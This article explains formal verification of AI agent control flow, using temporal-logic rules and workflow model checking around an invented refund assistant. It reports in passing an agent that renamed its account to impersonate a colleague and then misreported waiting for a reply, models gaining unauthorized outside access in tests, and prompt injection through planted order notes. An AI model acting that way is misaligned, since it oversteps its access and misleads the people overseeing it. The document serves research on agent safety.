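# Formal verification of agent control flow as a complement to alignment training

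## How an agent acts, and which part of it can be proved safe

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act through tools over many steps, such as looking up a record, running a program or paying an invoice. The model only produces text, and ordinary software reads that text, carries out the actions it requests and feeds back the results. Training the model makes good actions more likely. The surrounding software is an ordinary program, so developers can also use formal verification, an older and stricter method, which proves that every behaviour of a mathematical model of a system satisfies a stated rule.

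Researchers have begun to apply formal verification to an agent's control flow, meaning the order in which its steps and actions can occur, including branches, loops and approvals. *AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) describes checking observable control flow as "complementing rather than replacing" the effort to align the language model. Whether this division of labour is sensible depends on how an agent acts, and especially on how little of the acting the model does.

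### The agent loop

The example here is an invented one, a refund assistant for an online shop. It has five tools.

| Tool | Arguments | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| verify_identity | customer number, one-time code | compares the code with the one the shop sent; returns pass or fail |
| read_order | order number | returns the order record, including the price paid |
| ask_human | question | puts the question to a member of staff; returns the answer |
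| issue_refund | order number, amount | pays the money back |
| send_email | recipient, text | sends the message |

A customer writes that the lamp in order 4417 arrived broken. The run then goes like this:

1. The orchestration code, which is the ordinary software that runs the loop, assembles a context: the shop's instructions, a description of the five tools and the customer's message.
2. The model reads the context and produces a tool call, a structured request with a tool name (here verify_identity) and arguments.
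3. The orchestration code extracts the name and the arguments and runs the matching function.
4. The code appends the result to the context and queries the model again.
5. The cycle repeats, perhaps through read_order, issue_refund and send_email, until the model produces a plain message with no tool call in it.

Commercial agents work the same way. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this cycle for the Claude models and adds that "the model never runs anything on its own". In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) traces the cycle in OpenAI's coding agent. The model requests a shell command that prints a file, and the software runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt, and queries the model again with the longer prompt. One user request can lead to hundreds of such calls.

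So every proposal passes through the shop's own code, at step 3, before it takes effect. The exceptions are tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, including web search and code execution. Those servers run the tools in an inner loop and usually report it to the customer's application only afterward. A proof about the shop's code would not cover those tools.

### Order, data and meaning

The shop will want rules for its assistant, and these can be of different kinds. Some are about order, such as "No refund before identity is verified." A program can check this rule using only the trace, the recorded sequence of tool calls and results. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, gives a similar rule, that authentication must precede data access, as an example of a constraint that a fluent and plausible plan can break.

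The rule "Never refund more than the customer paid" is about data, so a checker can't enforce it from the names of the calls alone. It has to compare the amount in issue_refund with the price in the order record, and verify that the price came from the record and not from a sentence in the customer's complaint.

Whether an agent has obeyed the rule "Do not mislead the customer about why the refund is smaller than expected" depends on what its email means. Software processes the email as a string of characters, and comparing fields cannot settle whether it misleads. The proofs in *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) cover rules about actions, arguments and system state, but not truthfulness or deception. The rule library in *AgentVerify* (2026) does have a template stating that responses to people are never deceptive. But "deceptive" is a yes-or-no label in the logic, which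 a person or another model has to supply, and any mistake in the label carries over to the verdict.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that contains all of this. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A rule against changing user accounts would have stopped the renaming. Catching the misdirected message requires a check on data, in this case the recipient field. No rule about permitted calls would have corrected the agent's reports that it was waiting for an answer, which Alex could not give, because that error was in what the reports meant.

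### What alignment training gives

Alignment training aims to make a model's behaviour follow intended values and instructions. In the common methods, people or other models compare candidate outputs, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (its billions of numerical parameters) to make the preferred outputs more probable. Unlike proof, alignment training can address properties that depend on meaning, such as whether an assistant's emails are honest. Dantas and colleagues class its requirements as soft constraints, which shape a training objective but are never written as formulas that a checker could evaluate. Training may make a forbidden tool call extremely improbable, but it does not establish that the probability is zero in every context the model will meet.

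Developers therefore test a sample of runs. If the refund assistant breaks no rule in 3,000 independent test runs, the true rate of violations is below about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence (the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs). This holds only if the test runs resemble the real ones, and they may not. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), models that committed no violations as plain chatbots did commit them when stress-tested with tools.

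Published results of zero can also be hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares several developers' reports. OpenAI's figure comes from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic's is a count of tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, and Google's allows 5 to 30 attempts, depending on difficulty. None of these numbers can be used directly as n in the calculation above.

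Even the search for past failures is a sampling problem. In 2026 Anthropic used an agent to scan about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The scan found three cases but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. After incidents of this sort, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1. That is a reasonable way to treat such evidence, which can inform an estimate of risk but cannot prove that an agent is safe.

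### How small error rates add up

Long runs make small rates matter. If a step succeeds with probability p, and each step succeeds or fails independently of the others, then n steps all succeed with probability p^n. At 99.9% per step,

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37,

so an agent that gets all but one step in a thousand right would finish a 1,000-step task without error only about 37% of the time. At 99% per step the chance drops below one half by step 69. The same formula also has an encouraging side, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) brings out: small gains in step accuracy buy large gains in length. At 99.99% per step, the 1,000-step task succeeds about 90% of the time.

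Real agents do not follow the formula closely. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 dependent tasks and compared the results with the rates expected if tasks succeeded or failed independently. Excluding two test worlds whose longest chain no model passed, the predicted success rate for 20 tasks was 41.4% and the observed rate was 74.4%. Part of the gap is an artefact of grading, which skips some intermediate steps in a chain, but part seems real, because a model that succeeds at the early tasks in a given setting tends to succeed at the later ones.

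In February 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord also gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate, which he had earlier proposed as a starting point. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk of failure falls during a task for every model in the data. With a falling risk, agents succeed more often on long tasks, and less often on short ones, than a constant failure rate would predict.

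In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), by contrast, mean accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. The two findings may be compatible. Hamilton's rate covers only agents that have not yet failed, which are disproportionately those on tasks that suit them. The accuracy figures include steps taken after an error, and an agent that has gone wrong rarely recovers. Wang and colleagues found something similar in 95 failed runs annotated by a language model. The original error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it.

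The 37% figure assumes that errors are independent, so it is better as an illustration than as a forecast for any particular agent. Even if errors cluster, the expected number of forbidden proposals equals their average rate per step times the number of steps. Suppose the refund assistant proposes an unverified refund only once in a million steps on average. A shop with 100,000 conversations a month, at ten steps each, should still expect about one such proposal every month. Better training lowers the rate, but code that blocks these proposals prevents the refunds from being paid whatever the rate is.

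### Proving facts about the code

Testing such code means running it on some inputs, while a proof covers all of them by reasoning about the program's text. Suppose the refund assistant's orchestration code keeps a variable called *verified*, which is false at the start of each run. Only the line that handles a pass from verify_identity sets it to true. Before contacting the payment service, the code checks the variable, and if it is false, the code returns an error and pays nothing.

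The claim to prove is that no refund ever precedes a successful identity check. At the start of a run nobody has received a refund, so the claim holds. Now suppose it holds after some number of steps, and the model produces its next output. A call to verify_identity, read_order, ask_human or send_email pays no money, so the claim still holds. A plain message ends the run, and the code rejects malformed output, so neither leads to a refund. A call to issue_refund leads to a payment only when *verified* is true, and the variable can be true only if an identity check has already passed. These are the only possible outputs, so the claim holds after the next step too, and by induction after any number of steps.

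The proof assumes that the language model may output any action its interface allows, however foolish or hostile. This is called the havoc assumption. Moon and Varshney express it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, by declaring the model as a procedure with no body, so the checker must consider every possible action. They call the resulting guarantee universal. On their scale, alignment training reaches at most a distributional guarantee, which holds for inputs drawn from a stated distribution.

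Because the proof assumes the model could propose anything, it still holds if a stranger plants instructions in an order note and takes control of the model's proposals. It also holds if the shop replaces the model with a newer one, as long as the code and tools stay the same, whereas the shop would have to collect the statistical evidence again.

But the havoc assumption limits what can be proved. Under it, the model might call read_order forever or stop at once with an apology, so nobody can prove that a customer with a broken lamp ever gets the money back. Training remains necessary because, although the code can rule out a wrongful refund, a rightful one requires a competent and well-disposed model.

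It would be more satisfying to prove that the model itself is well disposed. Some proofs about neural networks are possible. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025), for example, presents a method for checking agents built from several kinds of network against rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Scale is one obstacle to doing this for a frontier model, because an exact analysis has to divide into cases at the network's nonlinear units, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of units. *AgentVerify* treats the problem as intractable for large models, but its experiment doesn't support that claim because it tested only a small text classifier. Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to define honesty or good intentions as a formula over input and output text, and nobody knows how to do that.

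The code around the model presents neither difficulty, because it is comparatively small and engineers wrote it with definite states that rules can refer to. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) gives 17 temporal-logic properties for the top-level program that splits up a user's task and 14 for the life of each subtask. Moon and Varshney went further and completed a proof for PocketFlow, a minimal agent framework, and Dafny checked each path through the code in under three seconds. The interface in their proof had only four kinds of action. How useful such a proof is depends heavily on which actions the interface allows. The refund assistant's five tools each do one narrow thing, but a coding agent's shell tool accepts any command, so a proof that the agent "only calls the shell" would rule out almost nothing.

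The protection a proof gives also depends on what the code records. Suppose a caller passes the identity check as one customer and then requests a refund on another customer's order. The variable *verified* is true, so the code pays the refund without breaking the rule that was proved.

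## Choosing what to observe and writing the rules

The refund assistant's code recorded that somebody had passed the identity check, but not who. A better formula would not have closed that gap, because a formula can only refer to facts that the software records. So the authors of a specification (the set of formal rules against which a system is checked) have to choose what to observe before they can write the rules. The shop wants four:

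- **R1:** no refund before identity is verified.
- **R2:** a refund over $100 needs human approval of that order and amount.
- **R3:** refunds to one customer total at most $500 a day.
- **R4:** no email contains another customer's personal data.

### From events to propositions

The software produces a log of events, each with a tool name, arguments and perhaps a result. Temporal logic deals in propositions, which are statements that are either true or false at each step of a run. Somebody has to define a mapping from events to propositions, called an abstraction. For R1 it might look like this:

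| Event in the log | Proposition true at this step |
|---|---|
| verify_identity requested for customer 88 | none |
| verify_identity returns "fail" | none |
| verify_identity requested again for customer 88 | none |
| verify_identity returns "pass" | verified |
| issue_refund pays $60 on order 4417 | refund |

Small choices in the mapping matter. *Authoring temporal policies*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes three kinds of event that an action can produce in Dogwood, AWS's rule language for agents. A *request* event marks an authorized call, a *response* event marks a call that returned successfully, and an *error* event marks a call that failed or that a policy denied. If the shop defined "verified" as a request to verify_identity, a caller could type any code and then collect a refund. Using the response event alone would not prevent this, because the tool also returns successfully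 when it reports that the code is wrong. The proposition "verified" therefore has to depend on the result inside the response.

An abstraction is too coarse if it makes a good run and a bad run look the same. Suppose customer A passes the identity check in two runs, then gets a refund on A's own order in one and on B's order in the other. The mapping above turns both runs into "verified, refund", so every formula built from these two propositions gives the same result for both and is wrong about one of them. Recording the customer in both propositions fixes this.

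Coarse propositions can also leave the hard part of a rule unspecified. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) used language models to translate Virginia's driving laws into temporal logic, with a vocabulary of 352 propositions. The law on aggressive driving lists several kinds of conduct, such as speeding and following too closely, but the system reduced it to a formula meaning "never drive aggressively", with aggressive driving as a single proposition. The formula is faithful to the law, but someone still has to work out when the proposition is true.

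Recording every detail can also give the state (what the checker remembers between events) too many possible values to check one by one. If the state holds one customer's refund total in cents, from $0 to $500, it has 50,001 possible values. With three customers, it has about 1.25 × 10^14. Rule writers therefore keep only the distinctions that their rules use. "The amount is over $100" can be one proposition, and if the code treats all customers alike, tracking one arbitrary customer is enough. *AgentVerify* describes each state by a category, an operation and a resource, for example a tool, an invocation and the tool's name. This can express a rule that one tool must run before another, but it leaves out the refund amount.

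### Two ways to write R1

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs, adds operators for time to the usual "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). Some versions include operators that refer to the past.

| Formula | When it is true at a given step |
|---|---|
| X p | p is true at the next step |
| G p ("always") | p is true now and at every later step |
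| F p ("eventually") | p is true now or at some later step |
| p U q ("until") | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that |
| p W q ("weak until") | p U q is true, or p is true for the rest of the run |
| O p ("once") | p is true now or was true at some earlier step |
| p S q ("since") | q is true now or was true earlier, and p has been true at every step after that |

R1 sounds like an "until" rule, with no refund until identity is verified, so a natural first attempt is

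¬refund U verified.

Three short runs show what is wrong with it.

| Run | ¬refund U verified | ¬refund W verified |
|---|---|---|
| The customer passes the identity check, then gets a refund | accepts | accepts |
| The customer gets a refund, then passes the identity check | rejects | rejects |
| The customer asks about opening hours and leaves | rejects | accepts |

Nothing bad happens in the run about opening hours. The strong "until" rejects it because p U q is true only if q actually happens, so the formula requires every customer to pass an identity check. Weak until drops that requirement. An equivalent version looks backward from the refund:

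G (refund → O verified).

The mistake also changes what kind of rule R1 is. With weak until, R1 is a safety property, so every violation occurs at a definite point in a run, here the first refund without an earlier identity check. The strong version adds F verified, a liveness property, which requires verification to happen eventually and which no finite part of an endless run can refute. Under the havoc assumption, the strong version of R1 is unprovable because the model might never call verify_identity.

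Agent runs usually end, so many authors use LTLf, a variant of LTL that interprets formulas over finite traces. This change can make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Saha and colleagues give the example of a formula that requires p to be true now and, whenever p is true, requires it to be false at the next step and true again at the step after. An endless run can satisfy this formula by alternating p between true and false, but no finite run can, because whenever p is true, it must be true again two steps later.

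### A published rule with the order reversed

Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, present a tool for checking agent workflows. One of their example policies, labeled "Deploy approval", is

tool:deploy -> F tool:approve.

The formula requires an approval to follow a deployment, so it accepts an agent that deploys first and asks afterward. Xavier and colleagues cite change-management controls as the motive, and such controls normally require somebody to approve a change before it goes live. In the terms specification writers use, the policy is a *response* rule, in which q must follow p, but its purpose calls for a *precedence* rule, in which q must come before p.

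The tool checks an even weaker version of the formula. It compiles the policy into an automaton with three states: idle, waiting and violated. A deployment moves the automaton from idle to waiting, and an approval moves it back. The automaton enters the violated state only if a second deployment occurs while it is waiting, so an agent that deploys once and never gets approval passes.

The intended rule is that no deployment may happen before approval, written G (deploy → O approve) or, equivalently, ¬deploy W approve. Agentproof's language has no past-time operators and doesn't allow "not" inside an "until", so its users can't write either version directly. All 15 example policies fit the language, but Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that a language's designers are unlikely to propose rules it cannot express.

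Even the corrected formula lets one approval cover every later deployment. If each deployment needs its own approval, the rule becomes

G (deploy requested → (¬deploy completed S approved)),

so that a completed deployment uses up the approval. AWS gives the same pattern for transfers of money. The formula separates requests from completions because otherwise the deployment awaiting a decision would count against itself. The separation has a cost, though. If an agent makes two requests in quick succession, both satisfy the rule, since neither deployment has finished when the second request arrives.

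### Rules that need data

To close the gap between customers A and B, R1 needs a variable. Writing ∀c for "for every customer c", the full rule is

G ∀c (refund(c) → O verified(c)).

The issue_refund call contains an order number and an amount but no customer, so the code has to look up c in the order record. It should not accept a customer number from the model, because that number could be wrong.

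R2 needs variables for the order and the amount:

G ∀o ∀a ((refund(o, a) ∧ a > 100) → O approved(o, a)).

Without the order number and amount, the rule would be "every large refund comes after some approval". An employee could approve a $120 refund on order 4417, and the agent could then pay $900 on order 5020. AWS's *Temporal policies* has a similar rule that permits a share sale only if somebody approved the same stock and number of shares within the past hour.

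R2 is also hard to check with the current tools. The assistant's ask_human tool takes a free-text question and returns a free-text answer, so no field in the log holds the approved order or amount. A checker would have to interpret a sentence such as "Yes, that's fine," and changing the tool is much easier. From here on, ask_human also takes an order number and an amount when the assistant needs approval, and the staff member answers with a yes or no that the code can read.

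Some rule languages cannot relate one event to another. Dogwood extends one of them, an older AWS language called Cedar, which judges each request without regard to what happened before. InfoQ (2026), reporting on Dogwood in August, points out that teams often want rules about sequences of actions, which Cedar cannot describe. A developer who uses Cedar alone has to store the history elsewhere and supply the relevant facts with each request.

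### A rule that needs a counter

R3 depends on a sum. Let T(c, d) be the total that the shop has refunded to customer c on day d so far. The total starts at zero, and each refund adds its amount. Then R3 is

G ∀c ∀d (T(c, d) ≤ 500).

The formula is short because a counter keeps the running total of refunds. With only true-or-false propositions, the rule writer would have to list every combination of refunds that exceeds $500. Dogwood has a built-in sum for such rules. In AWS's example, the rule blocks any transfer that would bring the total over five minutes to $3,000 or more, so it allows two $1,000 transfers and denies a third.

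Copying that example for R3 would introduce several errors. The example blocks a total that *reaches* the limit, whereas R3 allows exactly $500. It also adds up authorized requests, so a refund that the payment service later rejected would still count toward the customer's limit. Most seriously, Dogwood's sums cover only one session, so a customer who opened two conversations could collect $500 in each. AWS warns that a caller can reset a limit by starting a new session. R3 therefore needs a total from the shop's payment records, and the code has to update it safely when two refunds arrive at once.

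Someone must also decide what "a day" means. If it is a calendar day, a customer can receive $500 at 11:55 p.m. and another $500 ten minutes later. If it is any 24-hour period, the second refund breaks the rule.

### A rule that needs judgment

R4 is easy to write in temporal logic:

G ∀c ∀t (email(c, t) → ¬other_data(c, t)),

where t is the text of the email and other_data(c, t) is true if the text contains personal data about anybody except c. The difficulty is in computing that proposition. A program can search the text for other customers' phone numbers and addresses, but it would miss "your neighbor who bought the same lamp". It would also raise a false alarm if two customers shared an address.

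Dogwood can combine a rule about history with a detector for sensitive information. One of AWS's examples permits a transfer only if the detector finds no account numbers in the request. Such a detector recognizes a type of data, but R4 depends on whose data it is. A customer may legitimately receive an email containing their own account number. A proof could still establish that the assistant never sends an email the detector has flagged. How close that comes to R4 depends on how often the detector is wrong, which the shop has to measure by testing.

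### How well models translate rules

Few shop managers can write these formulas, so researchers have tried using language models to write them. In early results, the formulas were usually well formed but often had the wrong meaning. Dantas and colleagues cite figures from Planetarium, a benchmark for translating descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. There, 96.1% of the files that GPT-4o produced were syntactically valid, but only 24.8% were semantically correct. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested the same model on translating 112 requirements from two aerospace systems into temporal logic. The model did somewhat better, getting 49 right. One of its formulas required an output at the moment the system entered a mode, which the requirement did not.

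The gap had not closed by May 2026. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a system built for the task, whose formulas were syntactically correct 93.7% of the time but equivalent to the reference 27.8% of the time. The paper compared this system with old general-purpose models, and newer ones do better. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents to translate. On a single attempt, the models' average accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2.

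Accuracy depends heavily on how complicated the rule is. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recover 897 distinct, randomly generated formulas, some very intricate, from English descriptions. Without examples, Claude Opus 4.7 was correct 67.7% of the time and GPT-5.5 62.8%. Success fell as the formulas became larger and more deeply nested, while the length of the English mattered much less. Models did far better on short rules. Saha and colleagues tested models on robot instructions averaging about nine words, after removing the ambiguous ones. Single models given five examples averaged 93.4%, and the NeuroSTAR system, which compares several candidate formulas, reached 96.4%. R1 is closer to these instructions than to Bayat's random formulas.

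Some of the apparent errors come from ambiguity in the English. For example, "First go to A, then proceed to B and stay there" does not specify whether the robot may pass through B on its way to A. Saha and colleagues removed 60 items from two benchmarks because of ambiguities like this. Bayat and colleagues reviewed paraphrases that every model had failed on and rewrote 29.3% of all the paraphrases, which raised average accuracy by about ten percentage points. A better model could not determine what the shop means by "a day" either, so it should request clarification.

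Models are also worse at connecting a formula to a particular system than at getting the formula's logical form right. English and Walker (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, found this across several translation methods. In Bayat and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.7's score dropped to 48.4% when the propositions referred to colored regions a robot could visit. This is another reason to fix the propositions first, as Newcomb and Ochoa suggest, and let the model write only the formula.

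The errors can be hard to see. One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and the models translated it correctly only 17% of the time. A typical answer was "if neither condition holds, the override is permitted", which doesn't forbid an override when one of the conditions does hold. The same mistake in R1 would produce "if identity is verified, a refund is permitted", and an unverified refund would pass.

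Templates avoid some of these errors, because an author fills in the blanks of a formula that an expert has already checked. *AgentVerify* has 23 templates, covering memory, tool calls, calls to outside services and skills, and interactions with people. For example, they require approval before a high-risk tool call, forbid deleting something and then sending an email, and require that every request eventually gets an answer. *AgentVerify* also includes a program that chooses a template by keywords such as "never" and "eventually". It produced a valid formula for each of six new requirements, but the results above show that writing a valid formula is easier than writing one that matches the intended requirement.

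### Finding rules that are wrong or empty

A vacuous rule holds for an uninteresting reason. It may be true of every possible run, as was one of the formulas NeuroSTAR settled on for 107 driving laws. It may also have a condition that never arises. If someone writing R1 misspells issue_refund, the proposition "refund" is never true, and the rule passes every run, including one that pays money to strangers.

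Software can find many of these cases. For each rule, it can check whether some run satisfies the rule, whether some run violates it, and whether the rule's condition can occur in the actual workflow. For R2, the last check looks for a run that includes a refund over $100. AWS offers a strict mode that takes the other policies into account and rejects any policy that is overly permissive, overly restrictive or ineffective. The other policies matter because Dogwood records a denied action as an error. If a rule depends on a response from an action that no policy permits, its condition never matches, so the rule never permits or forbids anything.

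But passing such checks is weak evidence that a rule is right. In the *NeuroNL2LTL* results, 86.2% of the formulas were syntactically correct, satisfiable and non-trivial. Only 27.8% had the right meaning, so more than half of all the formulas passed every automatic check but were wrong.

A count of blocked actions can also mislead. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a model translate an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent into Cedar, with automatic checks for contradictory and vacuous rules. In ordinary tasks with its default tools, the agent tried to write to a record in 89 runs, and the translated rules blocked all 89. They attribute their high block rates to covering more of the policy than earlier hand-written rules did. That may be right, since the policy requires confirmation before every write, but a single rule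 forbidding all writes would have got the same score.

Mutation tests give better evidence. The tester makes a small change to a rule and checks whether the verdict changes on any example run in the test set. If none does, either the set is missing a case or the two versions of the rule mean the same thing.

| Change to the rule | Run that reveals it |
|---|---|
| R1: weak until becomes until | A customer asks about opening hours and leaves |
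| R1: the customer is left out | A passes the identity check, and the agent refunds B's order |
| R2: the amount is left out | Staff approve $120 on an order, and the agent refunds $900 on it |
| R3: "at most $500" becomes "less than $500" | A customer gets $300 and then $200 on the same day |

The tester can also change the code. If the tester deletes the line that checks *verified* and the proof of R1 still succeeds, R1 was not constraining refunds.

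People can also judge example runs without knowing any logic. Bayat and colleagues have users confirm a formula by reading an English version that a program generates from it, though they have not yet measured how much this helps. For the deployment policy, a busy reader could easily accept "If a deployment happens, an approval eventually happens", but the run "the agent deploys, then a manager approves" shows that this rule allows approval to come after deployment.

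Software can pick out the most informative runs. NeuroSTAR converts each candidate formula into an automaton and searches for runs that one candidate accepts and another rejects. For the two versions of R1, these are exactly the runs that satisfy

G ¬refund ∧ G ¬verified,

so the shop manager only has to say whether a conversation with no refund and no identity check breaks the rule. NeuroSTAR puts such questions to language models acting as judges and returns their answers to the models that wrote the formulas. In Saha and colleagues' tests the judge was Kimi K2.5, which had also written some of the formulas. If every candidate contains the same mistake, there is no disagreement to find. Saha and colleagues accept this risk because in their tests the models were much more likely to be right together than wrong together.

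Reviewers need to see runs that a rule accepts as well as runs that it rejects. For each of 106 driving laws, Saha and colleagues had people judge one run that the formula rejected, and in 89 cases the judges agreed that the run broke the law. Checking only rejected runs can reveal that a formula is too strict, but not that it is too lenient. For example, Virginia requires drivers to pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle and stay stopped until it has passed. Saha and colleagues present NeuroSTAR's formula for this law as an example of its strengths, and the formula correctly uses "weak until" for staying stopped. But it uses "eventually" for pulling over, so a driver who ignores the siren and parks at the roadside half an hour later satisfies it.

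How the runs are presented also matters. A run shown as "Verified, then refund" looks fine even when one customer passed the identity check and the shop refunded another customer's order. Reviewers who see the original events, with customer numbers and amounts, may notice the mismatch.

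## Checking a workflow before the agent runs

R1, the rule against refunds before identity is verified, restricts the order of steps. In a free agent loop, the model chooses that order in each conversation. Many developers prefer to fix the order in advance by writing a workflow, where ordinary code determines which step can follow which and the model works within the steps, for example by reading the complaint or wording the email. Because the workflow specifies the possible orders, a program can check all of them before the agent handles any customers.

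### From code to graph

Suppose the shop rebuilds its refund assistant as a workflow with eight nodes: the five tools, a start, an end, and a router that decides what to do about the order. Each edge is a permitted move from one node to another.

| From | To | When |
|---|---|---|
| start | verify_identity | the customer asks for a refund |
| start | read_order | the customer asks about a delivery |
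| verify_identity | read_order | the identity check passes |
| verify_identity | send_email | the identity check fails |
| read_order | router | always |
| router | issue_refund | a refund of $100 or less is due |
| router | ask_human | a refund over $100 is due |
| router | send_email | no refund is due |
| ask_human | issue_refund | staff approve |
| ask_human | send_email | staff refuse |
| issue_refund | send_email | always |
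| send_email | end | always |

The edge from start to read_order is a mistake. A developer added it so that customers could ask about a parcel without entering a code, but overlooked that read_order leads through the router to refunds.

In LangGraph, an agent framework, developers write the workflow graph almost directly, with one command for each node and one for each edge. Other frameworks leave more of the graph implicit. CrewAI takes a list of tasks and a setting for how to run them, AutoGen derives the order of speakers from the type of group chat, and Google's ADK nests agents inside sequential, parallel and looping containers. Agentproof, a workflow checker by Xavier and colleagues (March 2026), has extractors that convert workflows from all four frameworks into the same kind of graph.

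Extraction errors can make the verdict wrong. A missing edge can hide a violation, and an extra edge can cause a false alarm. Agentproof's extractors recovered every node and edge in 27 test cases, but the cases were simplified stand-ins for real programs. Extractors can also mislabel steps. The LangGraph extractor identifies a human approval step by the word "human" in its name, so it would label ask_human correctly but label manager_approval as a model step.

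Real programs are harder to check. In *AgentFlow*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 5,399 Python projects built on agent frameworks. On a sample of 60 projects, the median graph from their extractor had 28 edges connecting 17 nodes. One older tool found a median of 4 nodes but zero edges, and another found medians of 2.5 nodes and 2 edges. Higher counts do not prove that the edges are correct, but nobody can check the order of steps in a graph without edges. Where the code allows several next steps, AgentFlow includes them all, so it misses less but raises some false alarms. When Wang, Hou and colleagues inspected 100 agents that had powerful tools but no reported risk, they still found nine risks that AgentFlow had missed. The causes included custom code around tools and tools attached only while the program is running.

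### Searching pairs instead of paths

A graph with a loop has infinitely many paths, so a checker cannot follow them one at a time. But checking R1 requires very little information about the past, and a small state machine called a monitor can track it with three states: *unverified*, *verified* and *violated*. The monitor starts as unverified and becomes verified when the identity check passes. If a refund happens while the monitor is unverified, it becomes violated and stays that way.

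Whether a run can go on to violate R1 depends only on the current node and the monitor's state. If two runs both reach the router with the customer unverified, their earlier steps make no difference to R1. The checker can therefore explore pairs of node and monitor state, and with eight nodes and three states there are at most 24 pairs. It starts from the pair (start, unverified) and follows every outgoing edge, updating the monitor with what happened at the node it is leaving. It adds each new pair to a list to explore. When the list is empty, the checker has covered every path through the graph, including loops.

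With the faulty edge in place, the search reaches 16 of the 24 pairs. Two of them, at send_email and end, have the monitor in its violated state. Because the checker recorded how it first reached each pair, it can work backward and print a witness path, which is a concrete run that breaks the rule:

| Node | Monitor on arrival | What happens | Monitor on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | unverified | the customer asks about a delivery | unverified |
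| read_order | unverified | the code fetches the order | unverified |
| router | unverified | the router chooses a small refund | unverified |
| issue_refund | unverified | the shop pays | violated |

Ordinary testing would find this mistake only if somebody tried a delivery question that turned into a complaint. Once the developer deletes the edge, the search reaches ten pairs, none of them violated, so no path through the graph breaks R1. If the shop still wants quick answers about deliveries, it can add a separate lookup node that leads only to send_email.

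The search is a simple case of model checking, which automatically searches all states of a finite model for a rule violation. Agentproof does the same search, exploring the nearest pairs first to keep its witness paths short. The number of pairs is at most the number of nodes times the number of monitor states, so for a given rule the work grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

Agentproof's rule language cannot express R1, but an optional structural check enforces the same kind of order for human approval. It deletes every human approval node and tests whether a sensitive tool is still reachable from the start. If it is, some path reaches the tool without approval. The same method would work for R1, since deleting verify_identity from the faulty graph leaves issue_refund reachable through read_order.

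Agentproof also takes its events from nodes, and the event at a tool node is just the tool's name. A failed identity check therefore produces the same event as a successful one. If the edge for failed checks led to the router, a monitor relying on these events would treat the customer as verified and miss the violation. Xavier and colleagues prove that their search overlooks no violation, but the proof covers only violations that show up in the events the graph records.

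### A false alarm about small refunds

R2 requires human approval for refunds over $100. A monitor for R2 can check that the workflow visits ask_human before issue_refund. With this monitor, the search reports a violation even in the corrected graph: start, verify_identity, read_order, router, issue_refund.

This path is legitimate because the router takes the direct edge only for refunds of $100 or less. But the graph the checker searches doesn't include amounts, so the checker cannot rule out a $900 refund on that edge. Agentproof likewise treats every conditional edge as possible. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce false alarms but have not measured how often it does.

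The alarm is false if the router is a line of code that compares the amount with 100. If the router is a prompt that asks the model to pick the next step, the alarm is correct, because the model could send a $900 refund down the direct edge.

Silencing the alarm would be risky, because the graph would look the same if a developer later typed 1000 instead of 100 in the router's condition. A better solution is to split issue_refund into two tools. One rejects any amount over $100, and the other is reachable only when staff approve. The search can then confirm that every path to the large-refund tool passes through ask_human, but not that the small-refund tool rejects large amounts, because that depends on the code inside the node.

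### When a run ends with a duty unmet

Suppose the shop adds a rule that an email must eventually follow every refund. In Agentproof's language this is

tool:issue_refund -> F tool:send_email.

As with the deployment policy, the monitor reports a violation only if a second refund happens while it is still *waiting* for the email. Suppose a developer adds an edge from issue_refund directly to end. The search reaches the pair (end, waiting), and no further pairs follow it. The rule passes because no second refund is possible, even though some customers will get no email.

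Under LTLf, the version of temporal logic for runs that end, such a run breaks the rule because no later step remains in which to send the email. A simple fix is for the checker to count any pair that combines end with waiting as a violation, but Xavier and colleagues describe no such check. The gap also affects their "until" rules. The monitor for "a until b" reports a violation only if a stops being true before b happens, so a run that ends while still waiting for b passes. The monitor in effect checks weak until, although the paper's proof treats it as strong until.

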